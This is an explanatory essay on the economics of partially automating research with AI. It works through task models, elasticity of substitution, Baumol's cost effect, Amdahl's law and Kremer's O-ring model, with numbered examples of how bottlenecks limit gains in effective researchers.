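# Partial automation of research and the human steps that remain

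## Research as a set of tasks, and what counts as an effective researcher

Research is partially automated when artificial intelligence (AI) can do some of the work of producing new knowledge and people have to do the rest. Scientists already use AI systems to search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers. The systems are much less helpful for other tasks, such as handling laboratory animals or deciding which problem to spend the next two years on. Economists want to know how much research speeds up when AI does most of the tasks but not all of them. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, this depends on the share of research tasks that AI can perform, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole process.

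### A project taken apart

A team that wants to test a drug candidate against a cancer has to choose its question: which mutation to target, and why a drug might work on it. The team reads what others have published about the mutated protein and about compounds that have already failed against it. It designs experiments, including the doses and controls, and runs them first in cells, then in animals and finally in people. It analyses the measurements and writes them up. At several points, someone also has to judge whether a result is real, and whether the compound is potent enough and its side effects mild enough to justify the cost of the next stage.

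A task is one separable piece of research work. Benjamin Jones allows a task to be as broad as collecting data or as narrow as one laboratory technique, and the list of tasks differs by field. A cancer project may need cryo-electron microscopy and mass spectrometry, while an economics project on confidential US government data needs approval from the Census Bureau before it can start. How finely research is divided affects any claim about automation. Data analysis may look fully automated when it is treated as one task, even if one part of it, such as deciding which odd readings come from a contaminated plate, is still done by a person who was in the room that day. Tasks also differ enormously in size, so a useful measure of the automated share weights each task by the human hours it used to take.

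### Counting effective researchers

The research output of a group of people and AI systems can be measured in effective researchers, the number of unaided human researchers who would produce the same output. If ten chemists with AI tools produce as much research as twenty-five would without them, they count as twenty-five effective researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies nearly the same measure to AI alone, counting the remote human researchers who would make an equivalent contribution. It uses "parity" for the point at which AI adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

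The definition depends on what the larger unaided group would have done, which nobody observes directly. The number of AI copies that a company's computers can run is easier to estimate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power to sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. This estimate assumes that the AI already matches experts at AI research, with running costs like today's. Without that assumption, the number of copies can't be treated as a number of effective researchers.

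Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the standard growth model wrongly treats research labour as uniform, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and a 1999 chess game recounted by MacAskill and Moorhouse offers a rough test of the intuition. Garry Kasparov played against "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. Similarly, if the model in the drug project cannot tell a real effect from a contaminated plate, running it a thousand times does not give it that ability.

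Running time is also a poor measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how long the company's AI agents ran, so eight hours of useful work count the same as eight hours spent on a failed approach, and an agent that finishes a day's work in five minutes adds only five minutes to the total. OpenAI warns that such counts, like the amount of code its teams write, are easy to gather but have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

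### Substitutes, complements and weak links

Whether plentiful AI labour on some tasks raises a project's output depends on how well those tasks can substitute for the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in an input. The related elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which the best ratio of one task to another shifts when their relative cost changes by one percent. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

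Suppose that the output of a laboratory depends on two tasks of equal weight, running assays and analysing data. Call the amounts x and y and set both to 1 at the start. Economists usually combine them in this way:

R = [½ x^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches zero, R becomes simply the smaller of x and y. At σ = 1 it becomes the square root of their product. Now let AI multiply the analysis while the assays stay at 1 and nobody changes jobs. Output, which began at 1, becomes:

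| σ | Analysis × 10 | Analysis × 100 | Unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

With σ near zero, the extra analysis is worthless because every analysis needs a fresh assay to work on. At σ = 1, one percent more analysis always makes up for one percent fewer assays, and output grows without limit, though more slowly than the analysis does. Above one, analysis can largely replace assays, as it might if computer simulations became good enough to replace laboratory experiments. At σ = 2, the laboratory could stop running assays and still produce something, whereas at σ of one or below it would produce nothing without them.

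The important line runs at one. Tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one are complements, and for complements there is a limit that no quantity of the plentiful task can push output past. The scarce task is then a weak link: its low output limits the whole, however plentiful the others are. (O-ring production, a related idea, concerns quality: the qualities of all steps multiply, so one bad step ruins the result.)

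*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives a reason to suppose that research tasks are complements. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were above one, human researchers would not be necessary for discovery, and accumulating machines would be enough to make growth explode under fairly general conditions. Instead, US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He also notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

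This evidence is aggregate and concerns machines that could do far less than today's AI, so it does not settle σ for any particular pair of tasks. For instance, a good prediction of a protein's structure can save a laboratory months of experimental work, which makes the prediction and the experiments fairly close substitutes.

Complementary tasks also explain why automating part of a job need not make the person who does it less valuable. Charles Jones, in slides for a talk on the same essay, cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they are paid more, because they do more than read scans. The economics blog Conversable Economist summarises another of Jones's examples in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Software accounts for about 2 percent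 of the US economy. If AI made unlimited software available for free, the boost to the economy would still be finite.

### The Baumol effect

The discussion so far has assumed that people stay in the same role. In practice they move to where the work is, and the American economist William Baumol described the result in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). The paper divides economic activities into progressive ones, in which output per hour rises year after year, and nonprogressive ones, in which it rises only occasionally. Baumol's extreme example of a nonprogressive activity was live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of the players' labour in total, and audiences would be concerned by any attempt to use less.

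Wages in the two kinds of activity rise together in the long run, so the quintet keeps getting more expensive relative to, say, an air conditioner. People may buy less of the slow activity, sometimes until it nearly vanishes, as Baumol thought had happened to the building of stately homes. But if they keep the two outputs in a fixed proportion, more and more of the labour force has to move into the slow activity. The Baumol effect is this rising share of cost and effort taken by activities whose productivity grows slowly. Research with strongly complementary tasks resembles the fixed-proportion case, since assays can't be analysed until someone has run them.

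If a laboratory has 100 working hours a week and each sample needs 24 minutes at the bench and 36 minutes of analysis, the staff can process 100 samples a week, spending 40 hours at the bench and 60 on analysis. Making analysis ten times as fast cuts the time per sample to 27.6 minutes and raises output to 217 samples a week, with bench work taking up 87 of the 100 hours. If analysis were a hundred times as fast as it was at the start, the staff would process 246 samples and spend more than 98 hours at the bench. Instantaneous analysis would raise output only to 250, because each sample would still need 24 minutes at the bench.

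The first tenfold speedup in analysis more than doubles output, and the second adds another 13 percent. Baumol's model gives a formula for this slowdown. If productivity in the fast activity grows at a rate r and the two outputs keep their proportion, total output grows at r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where t is time and K is the initial ratio of hours in the slow activity to hours in the fast one. With K at 40/60 and analysis speeding up by 10 percent a year, the laboratory's output grows at 6 percent a year at first. By the time analysis is ten times as fast, output grows at 1.3 percent a year.

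All of the gain comes from people changing tasks. In the table above, with σ near zero, a tenfold increase in analysis had no effect because the analysts could not move to other tasks. Here we assume they move to bench work, which is sometimes hard to arrange. A statistician may need years to become a competent cell biologist, and until then the laboratory gains less than calculated.

Aghion and colleagues applied Baumol's argument to the production of ideas, where growth is limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". OpenAI likewise expects its own researchers to spend a larger share of their effort on the least automatable tasks as automation proceeds. Baumol acknowledged that the difference between fast and slow activities is one of degree. He noted that the jet airplane had raised the productivity of a New York professor with a lecture to give in California. A research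 task that is slow today may also become fast, and the bottleneck then moves to another task.

### From effective researchers to the pace of progress

More effective researchers do not bring proportionally faster progress. Growth economists describe the link with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new discoveries from research effort and what is already known. In the notation that Tadepalli applies to AI research, it reads:

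rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas so far, and the rate of progress is the amount added to A per unit of time. R is research effort, measured here as the number of effective researchers. The constant δ only fixes the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. When λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. When it is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles progress, partly because some of their work overlaps. Two teams may test the same compound without knowing of each other, or five groups may race to solve one structure and four of them add little. Chan and colleagues give another reason, that some of the most valuable research is hard to split among many people. If λ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration and not measured, ten times the effective researchers gives 10^0.5, or about 3.2 times the pace,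 and it takes a hundred times as many to go ten times as fast. It is unclear whether AI systems duplicate one another's work more than people do, since copies of one model may tend towards the same ideas but can also share a record of everything the others have tried.

The exponent 1 − β describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports the best-known case. The density of transistors on computer chips grew at a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period, maintaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. He puts β at about 0.2 for chips and, if λ is 1, at about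 3 for the US economy as a whole.

The difference between those two values greatly affects how long a speed-up lasts. Suppose the number of effective researchers rises tenfold and then stays constant, with λ at 1. The growth rate also rises tenfold, then falls as A rises. It returns to its old level once A has slightly more than doubled if β is 3, but only after A has grown 100,000-fold if β is 0.2.

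In the laboratory with the 100-hour week, AI takes over the analysis, which used to take 60 hours, and does it instantly and at no cost. The laboratory's output rises to 2.5 times what it was, so each member of staff now counts as 2.5 effective researchers. If every laboratory in the field does the same and λ is 0.5, the field progresses about 1.6 times as fast.

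## From the share of tasks automated to effective researchers

The figure of 2.5 effective researchers for each member of the laboratory's staff rests on the assumptions that AI took over 60 percent of the working hours, that it did the analysis instantly, that everyone who used to analyse data could run assays instead, and that no amount of analysis could make up for a missing assay. Economists use a task model to work out how the figure changes when any of these assumptions fails.

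### The task model

Aghion and colleagues developed their version of the model for a whole economy. They arrange the tasks of production along a line from 0 to 1. Machines do a fraction of the tasks and workers do the rest, and total output combines all the tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. Tadepalli uses the same structure for AI research, with running copies of an AI model in place of machines. The mathematics isn't specific to AI research, so it can also describe a chemistry laboratory or an economics department.

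AI can do the tasks up to a point α on the line, and people can do all of them. Lengths along the line stand for human hours: if α is 0.6, AI can do tasks that used to fill 60 percent of the researchers' time. L is the number of researchers. X is the quantity of AI labour, counted as the number of people whose work on the automated tasks it could match. The output of a task, r(i), is the amount of labour that goes into it, so within a single task people and AI replace each other freely. Total research output is:

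R = [∫₀¹ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks, extending the earlier formula for assays and analysis from two tasks to a whole range. Without AI, L researchers who divide their time evenly give every task L units of labour, and R equals L, so R can be read directly as the number of effective researchers.

Tadepalli assumes that managers assign people and computing power in whatever way produces the most research. If AI labour is plentiful, people should leave the automated tasks to it and divide their time among the others. Each automated task then receives X/α units of AI labour, and each remaining task receives L/(1−α) units of human labour. Putting these amounts into the equation gives Tadepalli's formula for research capacity:

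R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Raising α concentrates the researchers on fewer tasks, which makes them more productive, and spreads the AI labour over more tasks, so each task gets less of it. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in the economy as a whole and called it surprising, since one might expect automation to make machines, rather than workers, more productive.

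### The ceiling with unlimited AI labour

Suppose that AI labour costs nothing and never runs out. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so X^((σ−1)/σ) falls towards zero as X grows. The AI term disappears from the formula and only the human term is left:

R = [(1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Dividing by L gives the ceiling relative to the human workforce, (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). This is the maximum number of effective researchers per person when AI does a share α of the work. For example, if α is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the remaining share is 0.1 and the exponent is −2, so the ceiling is 100.

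As σ approaches zero, the exponent approaches −1 and the ceiling becomes 1/(1−α). Computer scientists know this expression as Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it gets faster. If a program spends 90 percent of its time on a calculation that a new chip does instantly, the other 10 percent still takes as long as before, so the program runs ten times as fast. The same formula gives the laboratory's limit of 2.5, which is 1/(1−0.6).

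When σ is above zero, the ceiling is higher than under Amdahl's law, because plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of work on the others. A laboratory that can analyse each assay in a hundred ways may learn more from it, and can use the results to choose a more informative assay next.

### Researchers who cannot change tasks

All of this assumes redeployment, meaning that the researchers whom AI frees from its tasks move to the remaining ones. If the former analysts can't run assays, they stay where they are and add nothing to work that is already unlimited. Each remaining task keeps the L units of labour that it had at the start. The human term of the equation is then (1−α) L^((σ−1)/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives a lower ceiling:

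R = L × (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table gives both ceilings, relative to the human workforce.

| Automated share α | Freed researchers | σ near 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | move | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | stay | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | move | 10 | 21.5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | stay | 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | move | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | stay | 1 | 4.6 | 100 |

Redeployment multiplies the ceiling by 1/(1−α) at every value of σ. At α = 0.9 this is a factor of ten, because people who used to spread their time over the whole project now spend all of it on a tenth of the project. When σ is near zero, as in the laboratory, redeployment is the only source of gain.

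Real research organisations are probably somewhere in between. If α is 0.9 and half of the freed researchers can retrain, 55 percent of the workforce ends up on tasks that used to occupy 10 percent of it, so each of those tasks gets 5.5 times the labour. The ceiling is then 5.5 with σ near zero, about 12 at σ = 0.25 and 55 at σ = 0.5. Over time, a university or company can hire for the remaining tasks instead of retraining, which moves it towards the higher ceiling.

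Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, arrive at the lower ceiling by a different route. They ask how much US output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at one group of tasks, "assuming no other changes". National accounts record costs and not tasks, so they use s, the share of total costs that goes to the group. Output is multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

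If people start out doing every task in a research project and are equally productive at all of them, a task's share of the cost equals its share of the hours. Then s equals α, and the formula gives the ceiling without redeployment.

In their main example, software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and infinite productivity at everything it now does would raise GDP by 0.7 percent at σ = 0.25, 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75. For a small share s, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ). If the programmers and their equipment then moved to other industries and were just as productive there, GDP would rise by about another 2 percent.

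These gains are small mainly because 2 percent is a small share. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. Output then rises by 14 percent at σ = 0.25, by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level at σ = 0.75. In a research field where AI takes over tasks that make up 90 percent of costs, output rises tenfold at σ = 0.5 by the same formula, even if nobody changes jobs. The software example is therefore a poor guide to fields in which AI does most of the work.

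### When AI labour is limited

Computing power is expensive, so a laboratory may have far less AI labour than it could use. Suppose it has three times as much AI labour as human labour (X = 3, L = 1). At α = 0.5, research capacity is 2.5 if σ = 0.25, which is almost at its ceiling, and 3.0 if σ = 0.5, which is a quarter below its ceiling of 4.

At α = 0.9 the ceilings are 21.5 and 100, but capacity is only 4 in both cases. If all the researchers worked on the remaining tenth of the tasks, each of those tasks would get 10 units of labour, while each automated task would get only 3/0.9, or about 3.3, and would limit capacity. The laboratory does better if it moves 60 percent of its researchers back to tasks that AI could do, so that every task gets 4 units. Capacity then equals the total supply of labour, L + X, whatever the value of σ.

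Tadepalli shows that this happens once α passes X/(L+X), which here is 0.75. Above that value, teaching AI to do more kinds of task adds nothing unless the supply of AI labour also grows. Aghion and colleagues state the equivalent condition for the economy, that automation raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labour. The next table shows how much AI labour it takes to approach the ceiling at α = 0.9.

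| AI labour per unit of human labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 21.5 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21.5 | 93 |
| unlimited | 10 | 21.5 | 100 |

With σ near zero, nine units of AI labour for each unit of human labour are enough to reach the ceiling. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is ten times as high, but a hundred units get the laboratory only a little over halfway to it. Chan and colleagues' numbers for a leading AI developer imply roughly a thousand units, enough to get close to the ceiling in every column. A university department that pays for AI by the query might be much nearer the top row.

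X covers only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli's model leaves out the experiments they design, which may need a lot more. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about a model from the AI company Anthropic, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It estimates that if everyone at an AI company worked four times as fast, with no extra computing power for experiments, AI research would progress about 2.15 times as fast. The post calculates this by multiplying labour to the power 0.55 by experimental computing power to the power 0.45. It also treats labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would make progress about 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast.

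Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration in AI might fizzle out, though they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. A larger workforce without AI help would face the same shortages, so they mostly reduce the progress each effective researcher adds rather than the number of effective researchers.

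### How good AI is at its tasks

Tadepalli includes the quality of AI's work in X. Within a task, an AI that does outstanding work counts the same as one that does adequate work very cheaply. Benjamin Jones treats productivity as a separate factor, alongside the automated share and the strength of bottlenecks. In his model, a research team has a fixed budget instead of a fixed staff. It buys human labour and machine time at market prices, and gives a task to AI only if a dollar spent on AI gets at least as much done as a dollar spent on a person.

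Benjamin Jones's parameter for bottlenecks is θ, where σ = 1/(1−θ). His usual example is θ = −1, or σ = 0.5. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. He considers the case where all of these become infinitely productive, which would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25, or (1−1/3)^(−2). This is the ceiling with redeployment, with a share of spending in place of α. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 for the same share and σ, because there the freed resources stay idle, whereas in Benjamin Jones's model the team spends the money it saves on its remaining tasks.

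Even 2.25 is too high for AI alone, because non-labour spending includes microscopes, particle accelerators and the buildings that house them. If AI does half of the non-labour tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.44. When machines account for a third of the budget, making them one percent more productive speeds up progress by only a third of one percent, and the effect shrinks as they improve because their share of the budget falls.

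Much larger gains are possible when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. If AI is infinitely productive at everything machines do, progress can be up to 4 times as fast when it takes over a quarter of those tasks, and up to 225 times as fast when it takes over 90 percent. The 225 is the ceiling of 100 in the table above, multiplied by the 2.25 that comes from perfecting the existing equipment.

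The gain from automation also depends on how much better AI is than the people it replaces. In Benjamin Jones's model, automating every remaining task brings no gain if the machines are only just worth using. Jones and Tonetti find the same for the economy. When a firm automates a task at the moment the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, output does not rise immediately. It rises later, as the machine keeps improving relative to the worker.

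Using US data, they estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the private business sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023. This assumes σ = 0.3, and with σ = 0.1 the figure falls to 57 percent. Their data on automation are weak, however, because they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

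Benjamin Jones also calculates that, at θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of the research tasks people now do to speed up progress tenfold, even if it is infinitely good at them. He applies this to the future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, no number of such geniuses will bring a tenfold speed-up. But the threshold is sensitive to σ. Under the same formula, it is about 30 percent of human tasks if σ is two thirds, and 85 percent if σ is near zero.

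He defends θ = −1 partly by citing Amdahl's law, in which a computer's speed is the weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. The comparison doesn't quite fit his model. A harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 0.5 without redeployment, where the limit at α = 0.9 is 10. His research team can move its budget, which raises the limit at θ = −1 to 100. A computer also shifts its time to whatever is still slow, but its limit is still 10, so Amdahl's law supports σ near zero for a team that can redeploy. He has other evidence for θ = −1, including statistical estimates from hundreds of research fields.

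The gains can be large even when bottlenecks are strong. With σ near zero, AI that does the work that fills 90 percent of researchers' hours still makes each researcher count as ten, as long as AI labour is plentiful and people can move to the remaining work. The gains are modest when AI covers a small part of the hours, when researchers are stuck in tasks that no longer need them, or when AI labour is scarce or barely cheaper than human labour. Benjamin Jones expects large differences between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so a very capable AI could multiply progress enormously. Experiments take up much of the work in drug development and particle physics, so progress there may speed up only a little.

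### Counting tasks and counting hours

A claim that AI can do 90 percent of the tasks in some field usually doesn't mean that α = 0.9, because α is a share of hours and some tasks take longer than others. In a project with 100 tasks, ninety might take 40 minutes each and ten might take nine hours each. If AI can do all of the short tasks, it has automated 90 percent of the tasks but only 60 of the 150 hours, so α is 0.4. Amdahl's law then limits the project to 1.67 times its old output, instead of the ten times that α = 0.9 would allow. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.8 times instead of 100.

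This mistake is probably common. Tadepalli assumes that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length, measured by the time a human expert needs, and none that are longer. If this is even roughly true, counting tasks overstates the automated share, because the remaining tasks are the longest. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* gives an example from programming. A developer may use Claude, the company's AI model, for ten changes to a program in one day, but nine could be minor documentation updates and the tenth a critical infrastructure change.

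Weighting can also move the estimate in the other direction. Anthropic measured the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use Claude, then adjusted it for how often workers do each task, how long it takes and how often Claude succeeds. The adjustment raised the estimated effect of AI on data entry keyers and radiologists and lowered it for teachers and software developers.

Tasks have to be weighted by the hours they took before AI. Once AI does all the analysis, the laboratory's staff spend no time on it, and their timesheets would show assays as 100 percent of the work. An AI developer that wants to measure α for its own research therefore needs records from before its staff relied on AI, or estimates of how long people would now take without it. Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 task categories and weighted them by staff time, according to Tadepalli, but it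 has published only aggregate shares.

Measures based on output have a further problem, because AI changes what people choose to produce. Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90 percent of the code at a company, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI lets people easily generate lots of low-value code. The post on Anthropic's model adds that asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI can overstate the time saved, because people without AI would have skipped some of that work. The post's closest equivalent to effective researchers is "parallel labor acceleration", the factor by which a company would have to multiply its staff, adding similar people, to be as productive without AI as it is with it.

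The automated share also depends on what counts as the whole project. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones contrasts determining a protein's shape with helping patients survive a cancer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, does most of what the first goal requires, but the protein's shape is one early step toward the second. GNoME, another DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists knew of before, but Jones points out that someone still has to find out which of them are useful.

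Errors in the share matter most when the share is close to one. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 100 if AI can do 90 percent of the hours and 25 if it can do 80 percent. If a team used to work 100 hours a week and only people can do 20 of them, a survey that missed ten of those 20 hours would overstate the ceiling fourfold.

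## When the quality of one step limits the value of all the others

In the task model, a large amount of adequate work counts the same as a small amount of excellent work. This poorly describes projects in which one mistake can ruin the rest of the work. If the cells in a cancer experiment come from a mislabelled line, no amount of careful analysis will rescue the result.

### Kremer's O-ring model

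Kremer (1993) proposed a production function for work of this kind in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. According to The Scaffold's *the work that remains*, the cause was a rubber O-ring, a seal meant to keep hot gas from escaping a booster rocket, which lost its flexibility on an unusually cold morning and failed. That one failure destroyed the shuttle even though its thousands of other components worked.

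Kremer considers a product that takes n tasks to make. Leaving out capital, expected output is:

E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

B is output per worker when everyone does their task perfectly. The quality of a task, q, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after someone does that task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 percent of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or one who always reduces its value by 5 percent. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another.

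If we set the maximum value at 1, we can calculate a research project's value by multiplying the qualities of its steps. Ten steps at 0.9 each give a value of 0.35. Perfecting one of them raises the value only to 0.39, and perfecting nine raises it to 0.9, where it stays until the tenth improves. Perfecting the tenth step adds 0.1 when the others are perfect, compared with 0.04 when they are at 0.9. Losses also multiply, and Kremer calculates that halving quality in two tasks cuts output by 75 percent, however many other tasks there are.

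In Kremer's model, quantity cannot replace quality within a single production chain. Two mediocre chefs, quarterbacks or advertising copywriters, to use his examples, do not add up to a good one. A firm can run the whole chain again, but it gets more products of the same expected quality. The ceilings in the previous section came from a shortage of labour on the remaining tasks, so hiring could raise them. In Kremer's model, a laboratory that hires more people who run assays at a quality of 0.9 can take on more projects, but each project still loses a tenth of its value at that step.

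### The focus mechanism

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines to Kremer's model, along with a worker who has to divide a fixed amount of time among several tasks. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the newsletter aleximas sets out the algebra. The worker has h hours for n tasks. Spending h_s hours on task s gives it a quality of a × h_s, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is the product of all the qualities, so it is highest when every task gets the same time. Each task then has a quality of ah/n, and output is (ah/n)ⁿ.

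The firm can also rent a machine for any task, at a cost of r per task. The machine works at a fixed quality; call it z. If machines take over k tasks, the worker spends all h hours on the other n − k, and output becomes:

z^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism: automating one task gives the worker more time for the rest, which raises their quality. Output can therefore rise even if the machine does worse work than the worker did. Comparing output before and after shows that it rises when

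z ÷ (ah/n) > ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The left side is the machine's quality relative to the worker's original quality. For one task out of ten, the right side is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, so a machine less than half as good as the worker could still be an improvement.

This low bar comes from assuming that quality rises in proportion to time and without limit, which is rarely true of research. More time cannot improve a measurement that is already correct, and the eleventh day of checking usually finds fewer errors than the first.

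### A project with ten steps and a hundred days

A more cautious version assumes that quality levels off as a step gets more time. Suppose a researcher has 100 days for a project with ten steps, and a step that gets t days of work has a quality of 1 − 1/t. This formula is only an illustration, but it keeps quality below 1, as in Kremer's model. Ten days of work give a quality of 0.9, and twenty days give 0.95. Working alone, the researcher spends ten days on each step, so the project has an expected value of 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

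If AI takes over one step, each of the other nine gets about 11 days and reaches a quality of 0.91. The project's value is then 0.43 times the quality of the AI's step. It rises to 0.42 if the AI's work is excellent (0.99) but falls to 0.30 if it is mediocre (0.7), even though the researcher now does every other step better than before. The AI's work has to reach a quality of 0.81 for the handover to be worthwhile.

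The quality of the AI's work matters more when AI takes over more steps. If it does five, the researcher can spend 20 days on each of the remaining steps. The project is worth 0.74 if the AI works at a quality of 0.99, 0.46 at 0.9, and 0.13 at 0.7.

The standard that AI has to meet also rises each time it takes over a step, because the researcher then has more time for the remaining steps and does them better.

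| Step handed over | Researcher's days per step beforehand | Quality of the researcher's work | AI quality needed to raise the project's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 6th | 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 9th | 50 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10th | 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is one way that automating a task changes the return to automating others, the first of Gans and Goldfarb's results. The AI researcher Jack Clark quotes their description of a "rising 'barrier' to automating the last tasks" in his newsletter, *Import AI 440* (Clark, 2026). The barrier rises much more steeply in Gans and Goldfarb's version, where quality is proportional to time. To take over the last of ten tasks, a machine has to be ten times as good as the worker originally was, because the worker now has ten times as long to spend on that task.

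The calculation assumes that the researcher spends all the time saved on the same project, which is often not the best use of it. Suppose AI does five steps at a quality of 0.9 and the researcher still spends ten days on each of the others. A project then takes 50 days, so the researcher has time for two, worth 0.35 each. Together they are worth 0.70, compared with 0.46 for one careful project. A single project makes more sense when nobody can repeat it, for example because there is only one set of patient samples, or when one excellent result is worth more than two doubtful ones.

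People may also spend the time AI saves them on something other than research. According to the survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), AI raised the share of working time that its users spend on leisure by 1.3 percentage points. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, argues that employers who pay by the hour cannot stop people from spending extra time on tasks they enjoy. A scientist who likes programming, for example, may keep doing it long after AI could take over.

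### Why adoption comes in bundles

Gans and Goldfarb's second result is that firms may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable. Suppose the hundred-day project is worth $1 million if everything goes right, and an AI with a quality of 0.99 costs $78,000 per step. Automating one step raises the project's expected value by $75,000, so the laboratory loses $3,000. Automating a second step adds another $79,000, a third $81,000 and a fourth $79,000. Together the four add $314,000 and cost $312,000, so the laboratory gains $2,000.

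Handing over a second step adds more value than handing over the first because it improves a project that is already more likely to succeed. The gains later shrink as the researcher's own work gets close to perfect, and a fifth step would not be worth its price. The laboratory should therefore hand over four steps, but at $79,000 per step it should hand over none. A slight fall in price can cause this jump from none to four, and so can a slight improvement in the AI. Measured use of AI could therefore stay flat for a long time while the models steadily improve, and then rise suddenly.

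Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a different reason for bundling steps. They describe a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, a person has to check the draft. If AI also fetches and analyses the data, the person still checks only the report. The extra steps do add risk, because if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, a chain of three succeeds 86 percent of the time. When AI is reliable enough, it makes sense to give it even steps that a person would do better, because the neighbouring steps are already automated.

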